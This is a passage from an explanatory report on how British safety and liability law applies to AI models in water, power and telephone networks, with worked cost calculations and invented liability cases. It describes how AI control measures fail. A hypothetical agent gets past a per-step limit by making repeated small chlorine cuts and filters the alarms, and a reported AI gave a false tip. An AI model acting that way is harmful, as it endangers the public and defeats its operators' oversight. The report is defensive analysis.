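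Interlocks also break, and crews in a hurry bypass them. The company has to test the lock regularly, because a pressure sensor stuck at zero would release it even when the pipe is under pressure. It also has to control who can override the lock. Even a well-maintained interlock covers only the danger its designer had in mind, so a pressure lock would not stop a crew from opening a pipe full of contaminated water at low pressure.

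### Hard limits on actions

Some operators will want a model to act, for example by adjusting pumps to save electricity. Conventional software can then check each command and reject any outside a fixed range. The operator might allow the model to run a pump between 40% and 80% of full speed and to change the speed only once every ten minutes. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that if every output the limits allow is safe, the operator can trust the overall system without trusting the AI.

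Limits on individual devices prevent extreme commands, but not harmful combinations of ordinary ones. The model might cut off a hospital by closing two valves that it is allowed to close individually. A pump speed that is safe in winter might empty a reservoir in a drought. Engineers therefore need to set limits based on the state of the whole network, which is harder than setting them for one pump. The limits must also be in software that the model cannot change.

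### Human approval

Experiments suggest that human approval is a much weaker safeguard for AI than it looks, although companies often present it as the main one. People tend to accept a computer's suggestion even when they have the information to see that it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some also had a computer that warned them of important events. When the computer failed to give a warning, these students responded correctly to 59% of the events, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. Students also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable.

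Professionals do better, but not by enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
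|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. If a company assumed that a human check fails 1 time in 10, as in the factory vehicle example, but its controllers behaved like these radiologists, it would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about five.

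Controllers might do better than the radiologists, because a mammogram can be ambiguous and a valve is normally either open or shut. But the radiologists saw a wrong suggestion in nearly a third of the later cases, and a controller whose assistant is wrong once in 1,000 answers has much less reason to stay suspicious. The nuclear regulators warn that a person who becomes complacent because a system usually works is no longer an effective backup.

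Making someone formally accountable may not help much either. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found that telling airline pilots they would have to account for their performance did not significantly improve it, though pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. A clause in a procedure saying "the controller remains responsible" is therefore a poor substitute for a good check.

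HSE is researching a related problem, cognitive offloading, in a project called ThinkSHARP, but there appear to be no findings yet. Until there are, operators have to use evidence from medicine and aviation.

The water company could make approval more useful by having the controller record the valve positions from an independent source before seeing the assistant's answer, so that the answer cannot influence the check. It could also put known wrong answers into simulator exercises and measure how many its controllers catch. If they missed 6 out of 60, a claim that they miss 1 in 10 would have some support, although people are probably more alert in an exercise than on a real night shift.

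### Logging

A log can prevent the same mistake from hurting a second crew, though it cannot prevent the first accident. It also gives the company evidence of its own actions. CISA recommends recording an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and giving the system its own identity in the records so that investigators can tell its actions from those of a person or another machine.

Logs often fail because nobody reads them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". If the water company took two months to notice that its assistant was using an outdated procedure, controllers asking 20 questions a day would have asked it about 1,200 more questions by then. Someone therefore needs to compare a sample of answers with the valve records every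 week. The company should also keep its own copy of the log, in case the supplier deletes it or goes out of business.

### Version control and retesting

If the company fixes the model's version and retests before each change, its evidence will apply to the model it is running. CISA recommends starting on dedicated test equipment, then moving to more realistic systems that are not in live use, and only then to the real network. It also advises operators to set performance thresholds at which they go back to a system without AI.

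The company should also treat a new use as a change, even if the software stays the same. The nuclear regulators give the example of an AI camera system that detects fires in an ordinary building. Even a seemingly simple move to a room full of safety equipment could expose it to lighting and a layout unlike anything in its training data. Similarly, an assistant tested on clean-water mains might do badly on sewers.

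Freezing a model version is also risky, because its known faults and security weaknesses remain. An operator that delays every update until it has finished testing may be vulnerable to an attack that the update would have prevented. The operator needs a quick test for urgent fixes, and a rule that staff work without the assistant if the test can't be finished in time.

### A rehearsed return to manual running

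Being able to run the system manually protects the service when the model fails or its supplier withdraws it. It also makes a model that seems to be misbehaving easier to switch off. If a company cannot operate without the model, managers will be tempted to keep using it while they investigate.

BT had a backup when its 999 system failed in 2023, but poor instructions and staff's unfamiliarity with it delayed the switch. AI could make this problem worse by taking over the daily work that keeps staff in practice. CISA warns that staff may lose the manual skills they need during an outage, and suggests training them to check AI outputs against other sensors or their own senses. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest maintaining minimum qualifications for jobs that AI assists. They also want operators to decide in advance how a person will take control from the AI and when control may return to it.

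The water company could run one shift a month without the assistant and measure how long each isolation takes. This would also show whether it still has enough controllers. A fallback that needs six people would not work if the company had cut the team to three because the assistant saved time.

### Which measures would the law require?

None of these documents settles the legal question. CISA says its guidance is voluntary, and the nuclear regulators say their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance. HSE has not recognised either as good practice for water companies. Still, an operator that ignored a published warning from Britain's cyber security agency and its partners would find it hard to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

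The nuclear regulators also describe a sensible way to proceed when there is no dedicated standard. For an AI tool in a reactor control room, they would expect the operator to find the existing standards for control rooms and software, work out where those standards do not fit the AI, and add protection to cover the gaps.

Many of the measures are so cheap that nobody needs to calculate anything. Withholding control of the valves may save money, and an independent check takes minutes. An interlock costs more, so the gross disproportion test matters. Suppose that one would reduce the yearly chance of an accident that kills one person from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000, and would last ten years:

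1. The yearly chance of a death falls by 0.0005 − 0.00005 = 0.00045.
2. Over ten years, the interlock prevents 0.00045 × 10 = 0.0045 expected deaths.
3. At an assumed £2 million for each death prevented, the benefit is £9,000.
4. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company must fit the interlock unless it costs more than £90,000.

The interlock needs to work only nine times in ten to achieve this. A better one that reduced the chance to 1 in 200,000 would add just £900 of benefit, which would justify up to £9,000 of extra spending.

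The £2 million is a round figure. Rushton used £1.3 million in 2006, and government departments raise their values as prices and incomes grow. The Department for Transport's recent values for preventing a road death have been above £2 million. The limit rises in direct proportion:

| Value of preventing one death | Benefit | Spending limit with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| £1.3 million | £5,850 | £58,500 |
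| £2 million | £9,000 | £90,000 |
| £2.5 million | £11,250 | £112,500 |

The choice of factor matters more. If one technician faced the whole risk, a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000 would be close to the 1 in 1,000 that HSE treats as unacceptable for a worker, and a factor of 10 would be reasonable. If 20 technicians shared the work equally, each would face a chance of 1 in 40,000, and the company could argue for a factor of 3 and a limit of £27,000. The accident frequency is also a guess, because it depends partly on how often the model is wrong.

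### How lost supply changes the answer

Now suppose a grid company is considering the same interlock for a substation, where the accident would also cut off 30 megawatts of demand for two hours, a loss of 60 megawatt-hours. London Economics (2013), in *The Value of Lost Load (VoLL) for Electricity in Great Britain*, put the cost to households and small businesses at about £17,000 per megawatt-hour at peak times on winter weekdays. At that value, the outage would cost customers £1.02 million. The interlock is expected to prevent 0.0045 accidents, so the expected saving is £4,590.

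| Treatment of lost supply | Calculation | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | £9,000 × 10 | £90,000 |
| Added without the disproportion factor | £9,000 × 10 + £4,590 | £94,590 |
| Added with the disproportion factor | (£9,000 + £4,590) × 10 | £135,900 |

Under the 1974 Act, the company would probably leave out the inconvenience to customers, because Rushton counts only harm to people on one side and the company's own costs on the other. If the company had to compensate customers, it could subtract the compensation it expected to avoid paying from the cost of the interlock, as in the middle row. The 2002 electricity regulations require network companies to prevent interruptions so far as is reasonably practicable, which supports the bottom row, but it is unclear what factor a court would apply to an interruption that hurts nobody.

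The choice hardly matters for a large outage. If the accident cut off 600 megawatts for two hours, the expected saving would be £91,800, about ten times the safety benefit, and could justify the interlock without any disproportion factor.

But interlocks can cause outages too. If this one mistakenly disconnected 30 megawatts for two hours once in its ten years, customers would lose £1.02 million, more than seven times the highest limit in the table. The company should therefore prefer an interlock that stops work from starting over one that disconnects a live circuit, because wrongly blocking work only makes a crew wait.

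## What does the developer owe, and should more of the duty move to it?

Under current British law, a developer owes an operator very little that is easily enforceable. The 1974 Act puts duties on the makers and suppliers of work equipment, but those duties may not cover a model that runs on the developer's own servers. Strict product liability covers only physical goods, and developers' standard contracts leave most of the risk with the customer. Lawmakers in London and Brussels are adding duties for suppliers, mostly without replacing the operator's duty.

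### What section 6 requires

Section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* applies to anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work. Each of them must:

1. ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the article's design and construction make it safe for people at work to set, use, clean and maintain;
2. carry out or arrange the testing that this requires;
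3. give customers adequate information about the use for which the article was designed or tested, and about the conditions for using it safely;
4. send customers revised information when a serious risk comes to light.

The third and fourth duties would help the hypothetical water company most. If section 6 applied to the company's control-room assistant, the integrator would have to explain what its tests had covered. It would also have to warn every customer once it learned that the assistant was giving dangerous answers from out-of-date procedures.

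Section 6 makes a supplier responsible only for matters within its control, and the supplier need not repeat someone else's tests if it can reasonably rely on the results. An integrator could therefore rely on the developer's testing, although the Cambrian investigation showed that a test of a different version can prove little. Section 6 also excludes dangers that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Section 3 is stricter, since the prosecution in *EGS* did not have to prove that the company could have foreseen the risk. A developer might argue that it never expected anyone to ask its model whether a water main was empty, but that argument would be weak if it had advertised the model to utilities.

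### Is a hosted model an "article for use at work"?

Pinsent Masons' *Product regulations protecting workers* explains that an article for use at work is plant designed for people to use at work, or a component of plant. "Plant" includes any machinery, equipment or appliance. The Act does not require the design to be exclusively for work, so a model is not excluded just because people also use it at home.

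Software inside a pump controller is part of a machine and fits the definition fairly easily. A hosted model fits badly because "equipment" suggests a physical thing, and the customer receives only answers sent over the internet. The Act also defines supplying an article as selling, leasing or hiring it out. A prosecutor could call a monthly subscription a kind of hire, but a developer could reply that it sells a service. A model that anyone can download for free is hard to describe as sold, leased or hired out. No court seems to have decided any of these points.

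HSE adds that section 6 applies where more specific product safety law does not, so an AI model built into a new machine may come under other rules.

Another problem is that most of the leading developers are outside Britain. Section 6 makes the importer of foreign goods answer for what the foreign designer or manufacturer did, even though the importer had no control over it. An integrator that brought in control-room terminals with a foreign developer's model installed could therefore be responsible for the model's design. If the model stayed on servers abroad, it is not clear that the integrator would have imported anything.

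Section 3 could fill part of the gap, because it binds every employer and does not depend on the word "article". EGS was a supplier charged under section 3 over electrical components it had installed for someone else. An integrator that set up the assistant and loaded the valve records would be in a similar position. The link to a developer that trained the model for millions of customers is much weaker.

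### What the customer can sign away

Section 6(8) relieves a supplier of the first duty in the list if the customer undertakes in writing to take specified steps that are sufficient to make the article safe. The relief extends only as far as is reasonable given the terms of the undertaking. The subsection does not mention the duties to provide information and to update it.

Suppose the water company signs a promise that its controllers will check every isolation against the valve records and a pressure reading before a crew starts work. The integrator could then argue that it no longer had to make the assistant's isolation answers safe to rely on without those checks. A general statement that the customer is responsible for how it uses the product would probably not support that argument, because it doesn't specify any steps the customer must take.

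The undertaking may be sensible, since the company ought to make those checks anyway. But it is also a signed record that the company knew they were necessary. If a controller skipped a check and a technician was hurt, the prosecution could show that record to the jury.

### Product liability

Section 6 is criminal law. The main statute for compensation is the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*, which makes producers liable, even if they were not careless, for injuries caused by defective products. Pinsent Masons describes it as applying to physical products supplied to consumers. The Act's wording on personal injury is not limited to consumers, so the injured technician could use it if a faulty valve had hurt him, but a wrong answer from a hosted model is not a physical product.

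The Law Commission, which advises Parliament on law reform in England and Wales, thinks this is out of date. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) called the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. It opened a consultation on 8 October 2026, and the Law Commission's *Product liability* page lists its provisional proposals. Three would matter here:

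- "Product" would include software and AI systems, whether the customer receives them on a device or over the internet.
- The law would clarify who is liable when someone substantially modifies a product after supply, as an integrator might.
- Courts could presume that a product was defective, unless the producer proved otherwise, when the evidence was exceptionally difficult.

The presumption would help most with a general-purpose model, because an injured person has almost no chance of proving why the model gave a particular answer. But these are only proposals. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, the Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate.

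The European Union has moved sooner, with a new directive that covers software and AI in products marketed after December 2026, according to Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*. CMS's *Product Liability reform* says Northern Ireland will adopt the directive by 9 December 2026, so a technician there may soon have a claim that one in England lacks.

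An injured person in England can sue for negligence. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, considers the common law flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability for AI* describes the group's view that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it is not a legal person. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses one negligently. The technician would therefore find it easier to sue the water company than the developer.

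Product liability would cover little of the water company's own losses. The 1987 Act covers damage to private property, and the Law Commission proposes to extend it only to property that people use for both private and professional purposes. The company would depend mainly on its contract to recover the cost of a contaminated network.

### What developers' terms say

The wording below comes from standard terms and policies that developers published in 2024 and 2025. Developers revise their terms often, and large customers can negotiate their own, so an operator would have to check its contract.

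| Developer | Relevant wording | Meaning for a water company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usage policies bar "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review" and list critical infrastructure as one of those areas | A person must review the decision |
| Meta | The policy for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, bars uses that risk death or injury, including operation of "critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery" | The model may not run pumps or valves |
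| Google | Cloud terms bar activities where failure could be expected to cause "death, serious personal injury, or severe environmental or property damage" | Relying on the model to clear a crew for work is probably forbidden |
| Anthropic | Commercial terms warn that factual claims in outputs "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy" | Controllers must check each answer |

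These warnings are reasonable and agree with what CISA and its partners advise. They also make it very hard for an operator to claim that it trusted an expert. In *Nelson*, the Court of Appeal discussed companies that had good reason to trust skilled people, but a water company that let crews rely on the assistant alone would be acting against its supplier's warning.

Customers can recover little money under the terms either. Meta licensed Llama "as is" and "without warranties of any kind". OpenAI and Anthropic also supplied their services "as is", apart from any specific warranties in the contract, and generally limited their total liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. If the water company paid £100,000 a year and suffered losses like the roughly £38 million at Brixham, it could recover at most about 0.3% of them under that cap. Its contract is probably with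 an integrator, whose own claim against the developer may have a similar limit.

English law restricts such clauses. Under the *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977*, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and many other exclusions in standard terms must be reasonable. These rules might not apply to a contract under Californian law. The injured technician never agreed to the terms, so the cap does not bind him.

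### Regimes that bind suppliers directly

Contracts protect only customers with enough bargaining power to get good terms. Several newer regimes instead let regulators deal with suppliers directly, or restrict what operators may buy from them. This was their status in early December 2026:

| Regime | Status | Who has the duty | Effect on a developer whose model a British water company uses |
|---|---|---|---|
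| Critical suppliers under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law | Suppliers that a regulator designates | Possible, but less likely if an integrator stands between them |
| Critical third parties in finance | First four designated from 13 July 2026 | Designated suppliers to financial firms | None |
| Telecom vendor directions | In force | Telecom providers | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Developers selling in the EU | Indirect, through documents prepared for EU customers |
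| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure uses | Mainly the company that sells the finished system, and its users | Indirect |

**Critical suppliers.** The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would let regulators designate critical suppliers to the organisations that the 2018 network security regulations cover. In the version introduced in November 2025, a regulator could designate a company only if it supplied such an organisation directly, relied on network and information systems to do so, and could cause disruption with a significant effect on the economy or on daily life. If the water company buys its assistant from an integrator, the integrator is the direct supplier, even if the developer's servers produce every answer. A developer that sold access directly to a grid company would be easier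 to designate.

Business Quarter reports that the Bill would also require managed service providers, digital service providers and data centre operators to tell customers when an incident has probably harmed them. This could help an operator whose integrator had been attacked, but the duty would not extend to warning customers that a model has become less accurate.

Slaughter and May's *NCSC insights into what the CSRB means for the UK's critical suppliers* expects the Bill to become law in early 2027, with compliance deadlines probably running into 2028.

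In August the government proposed amendments that would let it ban providers of essential services from using technology it considers a national security risk. *UK essential-services providers face tech supplier curbs under cyber bill tweaks* (Howse, 2026) reports that it could also order them to remove, disable or modify existing products, and refer some transactions with suppliers for review. The worry is mainly about vendors with links to hostile states, according to *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (Woollacott, 2026). An operator could lose an AI product at short notice under such an order, which is another reason to keep a manual procedure.

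In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Commons that the government could not "rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess and manage their risks (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The government then tabled the clause on AI incidents. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Telecompaper described its purpose more narrowly, as learning how cyber incidents involving AI occur. Either way, the information would go to the government, and operators would benefit only if officials passed it on.

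Britain's most developed example is in banking. On 10 July 2026, the Treasury announced that it was designating companies in the Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle groups as critical third parties. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* explains that three financial regulators can now gather information from these companies, assess their resilience and enforce rules against them. The companies must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*.

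The UK government states that financial firms remain responsible under the regime for managing the risks from their suppliers. Oversight covers only the services these suppliers provide to the financial sector, so it would not protect a water company that used the same data centre. The EU has a similar arrangement for finance, and Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reports that regulators designated 19 technology companies under it.

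The *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* lets the government name a vendor as a security risk and direct telecom providers to limit their use of its equipment. In October 2022, the government directed 35 providers to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The power affects the vendor's sales, but the providers have the legal duty to comply. It is therefore much better suited to dealing with a supplier the government distrusts than with one whose product sometimes makes mistakes.

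### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* of 2024 is the clearest attempt to give each company in the chain its own duties. It does not apply in Great Britain, but a British company that sells AI systems in the EU has to comply.

Since August 2025, developers have had to keep technical documentation on their general-purpose models and give information to integrators, the companies that build products with those models. A water company would still have to get that information from the integrator. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

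Stricter rules apply to high-risk systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The company that puts the system on the market, usually the integrator, must manage its risks, test its accuracy, design it for human oversight and keep records. The operator must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it.

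The Act as adopted gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example of a safety component. An assistant that tells a crew whether a water main is isolated might count too, because a wrong answer could endanger the crew. One that only drafts maintenance reports probably would not.

A company that sells a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its component suppliers, setting out the information and technical access it needs. An operator that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one takes on the seller's duties. The original seller must then cooperate and hand over information, unless it clearly stated that nobody should convert its system to a high-risk use. If the seller's terms ban infrastructure uses, the operator could therefore lose its right to that help.

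These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules for listed uses, which include critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. Some other high-risk systems have until 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendments also expand the enforcement role of the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. The duties on developers are therefore in force more than two years before the duties on the infrastructure products built from their models.

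### The case for keeping the duty with the operator

The operator decides what the model is for. A wrong answer about a valve is harmless if nobody acts on it, and only the water company can ensure that a crew waits for a pressure reading before acting. The developer does not know which answers will reach a crew or what other checks the company has. If the developer had to make its model safe for every possible use, it might forbid the dangerous uses instead, as Meta did with Llama 3.1.

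A single duty-holder also makes it harder to shift blame. At Croydon, two companies shared responsibility for one tramway and neither assessed the risk of the bend. An AI assistant could easily involve four companies, including a cloud provider. If the law divided one duty among them, each could blame the others. Suppliers also go out of business, as Jarvis and Carillion did, while the water network still needs an operator.

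The duty also gives buyers a strong reason to ask for evidence such as test results before they sign a contract, because an operator may have to prove in court that it did enough. British nuclear operators do this with smart instruments, and some manufacturers open their records to make the sale. Business customers may have a similar influence on AI developers. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored higher in the transparency index, though there could be other reasons for that.

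### The case for moving more of it to the developer

The nuclear comparison is less convincing when the seller hardly needs the buyer. A developer with hundreds of millions of users loses almost nothing if one water company stops using its model. The water company cannot see the training data or the model's internal workings, and the developer may refuse to provide a version that stays unchanged or to give advance notice of changes. The Joint Committee on Human Rights made a similar complaint about technology companies that pass liability to weaker customers.

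Small utilities are the least able to assess a model. Most people in England and Wales get their water from large regional companies, which can employ specialists. But the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small, and some have only a few staff. Many of these systems could not do the 500 hours of testing needed to rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

Economists who study accident law often argue for putting a duty on the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For a missing pressure check, that is the operator. For an update that makes a model worse at reading tables, it is the developer, which can test the new version once before thousands of customers receive it. If the law puts the duty only on the operator, every customer has to search for the same fault.

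**Concentration.** The strongest reason to involve developers is that many operators may depend on the same model. Suppose ten water companies use AI assistants, and each has a 1% chance in any year of receiving a faulty update that disrupts its control room:

| | Ten unrelated models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given company is affected | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of companies affected per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
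| Chance that all ten are affected in the same year | Practically zero | 1% |

Each company's own risk is 1% either way, so a calculation under the SFAIRP test gives it no reason to pay for a different model. But a failure at all ten companies at once could be much worse than ten separate failures, because neighbouring companies could not lend each other tankers and engineers. Nobody's calculation includes that extra harm, so it would remain even if every operator complied perfectly.

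One reason for the finance regime, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, is that one supplier's failure could affect many firms or markets at once. Utilities have the same problem, as the Ericsson failure of 2018 showed for mobile networks. It is unclear how far British utilities already share models, because no regulator seems to have published a list.

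### Pooled assessment and refusing to buy

Defenders of the present approach can answer some of these points. Operators can share the work of assessment. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 5,000 hours of engineers' time, which is too much for most companies alone. Split among 20 companies, that is 250 hours each, half of what one company would need to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 alone. A group of 20 is also a more valuable customer than a single company, so a developer might offer it a fixed version of its model or better information.

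Rail companies already share audits of their suppliers through RISQS, a scheme that RSSB runs, and Yu's proposed national centre could test AI tools for the electricity networks. Narayan told the Commons that the government's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists. But they test the capabilities and risks of the most advanced systems, whereas a water company needs to know, for example, whether an assistant can read its valve records.

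The shared result would apply only to what the companies have in common. Each would still have to test the assistant with its own records, site names and procedures. The companies would also share any gaps in the test. If the test's engineers left out a common type of valve, 20 companies would miss the same fault, and each might feel safer because the others had accepted the product.

An operator can also refuse to buy, since no law obliges a water company to put a language model in its control room. This is the best reply to the complaint about bargaining power, because a company that cannot get the evidence it needs can keep its old procedure. The reply is much weaker when a vendor adds a model to software the company already depends on, or when the company has cut the staff who knew the manual method. Refusing also means losing any safety improvement the AI tool would have brought.

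Neither reply deals with concentration, the risk that too many operators depend on the same model. Pooled assessment might make it worse by steering every operator towards the one product that passed. Only a body that can see the whole sector, such as a regulator with power over suppliers, can decide whether this has happened.

### Adding duties without removing the operator's

The choice is not between the operator and the developer. After Hatfield, courts fined both the company that ran the track and the one that maintained it, and section 6 has always made manufacturers answer for their part while employers keep their own duties. Parliament could extend that principle to hosted models by giving developers a few duties over matters that only they control:

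- giving notice before a model changes, and keeping the old version available long enough for customers to test the new one
- warning customers about serious faults that the developer discovers or that other customers report
- disclosing how they tested the model and which version produced each answer
- helping investigators after an accident

These duties would give an operator much of the information it needs to meet its own duty, without requiring the developer to understand water mains. Warnings about faults would also reach small utilities that could never have found those faults on their own. The main objection is that a developer may not know who its customers are. Integrators could pass warnings on, but nobody can reliably reach everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

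A duty to correct faults would also give the developer more influence over the operator's systems, which a customer may see as a danger. In early 2026, for example, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic challenged the designation, but in September a federal appeals court accepted the government's argument.

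The case concerned military procurement and has no authority in Britain, but a grid company would have a similar worry about any developer that could alter or withdraw a model during an emergency. A developer that can send a repair to every control room overnight could also break the model in all of them. The company would therefore want prompt warning of a fault and the right to decide when to install the correction in its own control room.

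## Who would answer if a model contributed to a failure?

Usually the operator would answer to the regulator, even if a supplier's model made the mistake. Integrators and developers would mainly face claims for money, and the outcome would depend on their contracts and on which records survived. The three cases below are invented, and no British court seems to have decided one like them, so the outcomes given are predictions.

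The best guide to compensation claims is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by the lawyers Lavy, Munden and colleagues on how judges would probably apply existing civil law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published the final version on 7 July 2026, but it does not bind the courts.

### Invented case 1: a switching plan with a missing step

A network company uses an AI assistant to draft switching plans, which list the steps that make a power line safe to work on. One line can receive power from either end. The assistant's plan includes opening the switch at one end but not the switch at the other. A control engineer approves the plan after 50 seconds. The crew's supervisor is running late and skips the test that would have shown the line was live. A line worker touches it and dies.

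The company has probably breached section 2 of the 1974 Act, or section 3 if the worker was a contractor. The Electricity at Work Regulations 1989 also forbid work on or near a live conductor except in narrow circumstances. Because someone has died, the police would investigate possible manslaughter while HSE investigated health and safety offences.

The company would have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. It could argue, as in *Nelson*, that it had trained its supervisor properly and he broke a clear rule. But prosecutors could cite an earlier case, *R v British Steel*. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Corporate Manslaughter*, that case established that precautions by senior managers do not excuse a company if people at the operating level failed to take all reasonably practicable steps. The 50-second approval would also be hard to explain, especially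 if the company had cut its team of engineers when it introduced the assistant. A conviction or a guilty plea seems likely.

Investigators would want the assistant's draft, the approved plan and the approval times. The most important record might be a list of mistakes that engineers had caught earlier. If they had already corrected the same omission in six plans and nobody had acted on the pattern, the company would be in much the same position as the Croydon tram companies after the passenger's warning.

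**The suppliers.** The integrator is more exposed to liability than the developer. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks the maker of a narrowly targeted application may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, that users would struggle to spot them, and that the errors could cause harm. A tool for writing switching plans fits that description well. The taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable for an unforeseeable or poorly tested use of its general-purpose model. HSE could also consider charges against the integrator under section 3 or section 6.

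The company would pay any fine. The worker's family could sue the company, which as an employer must provide a safe system of work and cannot pass that duty to a supplier. In the taskforce's example, an NHS trust could be liable for a patient's injury from a faulty diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps. The company's insurer would probably pay the family, then seek a contribution from the integrator.

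Suppose the damages are £600,000 and a judge holds the integrator responsible for 25% of them, or £150,000. If the contract caps the integrator's liability at £100,000 and the cap covers this claim, the insurer bears the other £500,000.

Now suppose the integrator had recommended testing the assistant on lines with two sources of power, and the network company skipped the test to meet a launch date. The company would have almost no defence, because it had ignored an inexpensive precaution against this exact mistake. The integrator's share of the damages would probably fall. If a senior manager had cancelled the test, the police would also consider corporate manslaughter much more seriously.

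### Invented case 2: an agent that changes a chemical dose

The hypothetical water company lets an AI agent control the chlorine dose at a treatment works. A sensor correctly reports 0.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre, but the agent reads this as 5 and reduces the dose. Conventional software rejects any single cut of more than 10%, but it allows the agent to make ten cuts of 10% in a row, which leave the dose at about 35% of its original level. The company has also let the agent filter the chlorine alarms to spare staff from false ones, so nobody hears a warning. Bacteria survive the treatment and 300 customers fall ill.

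The Drinking Water Inspectorate could prosecute the company under section 70 of the *Water Industry Act 1991*. The company would have to prove due diligence, which would be very difficult here. An alarm wired directly to the sensor would have sounded, and a fixed minimum dose would have blocked the later cuts.

The crucial records are the sensor's original readings, the agent's interpretation of them and its commands to the dosing pump, all with matching timestamps. These would show whether the agent misread a good sensor or relied on a broken one. A&O Shearman reports that if the company had not kept them, a civil court could draw inferences against it or treat the customers' evidence more generously. In the criminal case, the company would lack evidence it needed for its defence.

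The integrator could face prosecution too if it ran the dosing system. The taskforce considers it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable in civil law for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that much depends on the system's capabilities and on how much supervision it had or should have had. A misread decimal point is easy to foresee. The water company is the obvious first defendant because it deployed the agent and removed the alarm.

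Customers might not need to prove negligence. Water is probably a "product" under the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*, so the water company could be strictly liable for supplying defective water, while the supplier of a hosted agent would not be. The company could then claim against the integrator, up to any limit in their contract.

Suppose instead that the agent had read the sensor correctly for six months, until the developer updated the model overnight. The inspectorate's case would hardly change, because a direct alarm and a fixed minimum dose would have worked with either version. But the company's claim for money could become much stronger. If the integrator had promised to keep the same version, the company could sue it for breach of contract.

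The update might also help the customers sue a supplier directly. The taskforce thinks a company may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has issued updates to deal with risks of harm. A&O Shearman points out that this could discourage helpful updates, though a supplier that withheld them would risk causing harm and breaching any duty it already had. The customers' argument would be weaker if the overnight update was only meant to make the model faster.

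### Invented case 3: a configuration that blocks emergency calls

A telephone company lets an AI agent write and apply the settings that route its calls. The company tests new settings on a copy of its network, then uses them in one region for a day before applying them everywhere. The next evening, heavy traffic exposes a fault in the settings. Emergency calls fail across the country from 18:00 to 22:00.

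Ofcom would investigate under the security duties in the Communications Act 2003, which require providers to take appropriate and proportionate measures. Ofcom's General Conditions are stricter about emergency calls, requiring providers to take "all necessary measures" to ensure uninterrupted access.

The burden of proof differs from that in the first two cases because Ofcom has to establish the breach. The company can respond to Ofcom's provisional findings and appeal against a penalty. It can reasonably defend the release, because it tested the settings and introduced them in stages. It would have more trouble explaining why staff needed four hours to restore the old settings when the agent could apply new ones in minutes.

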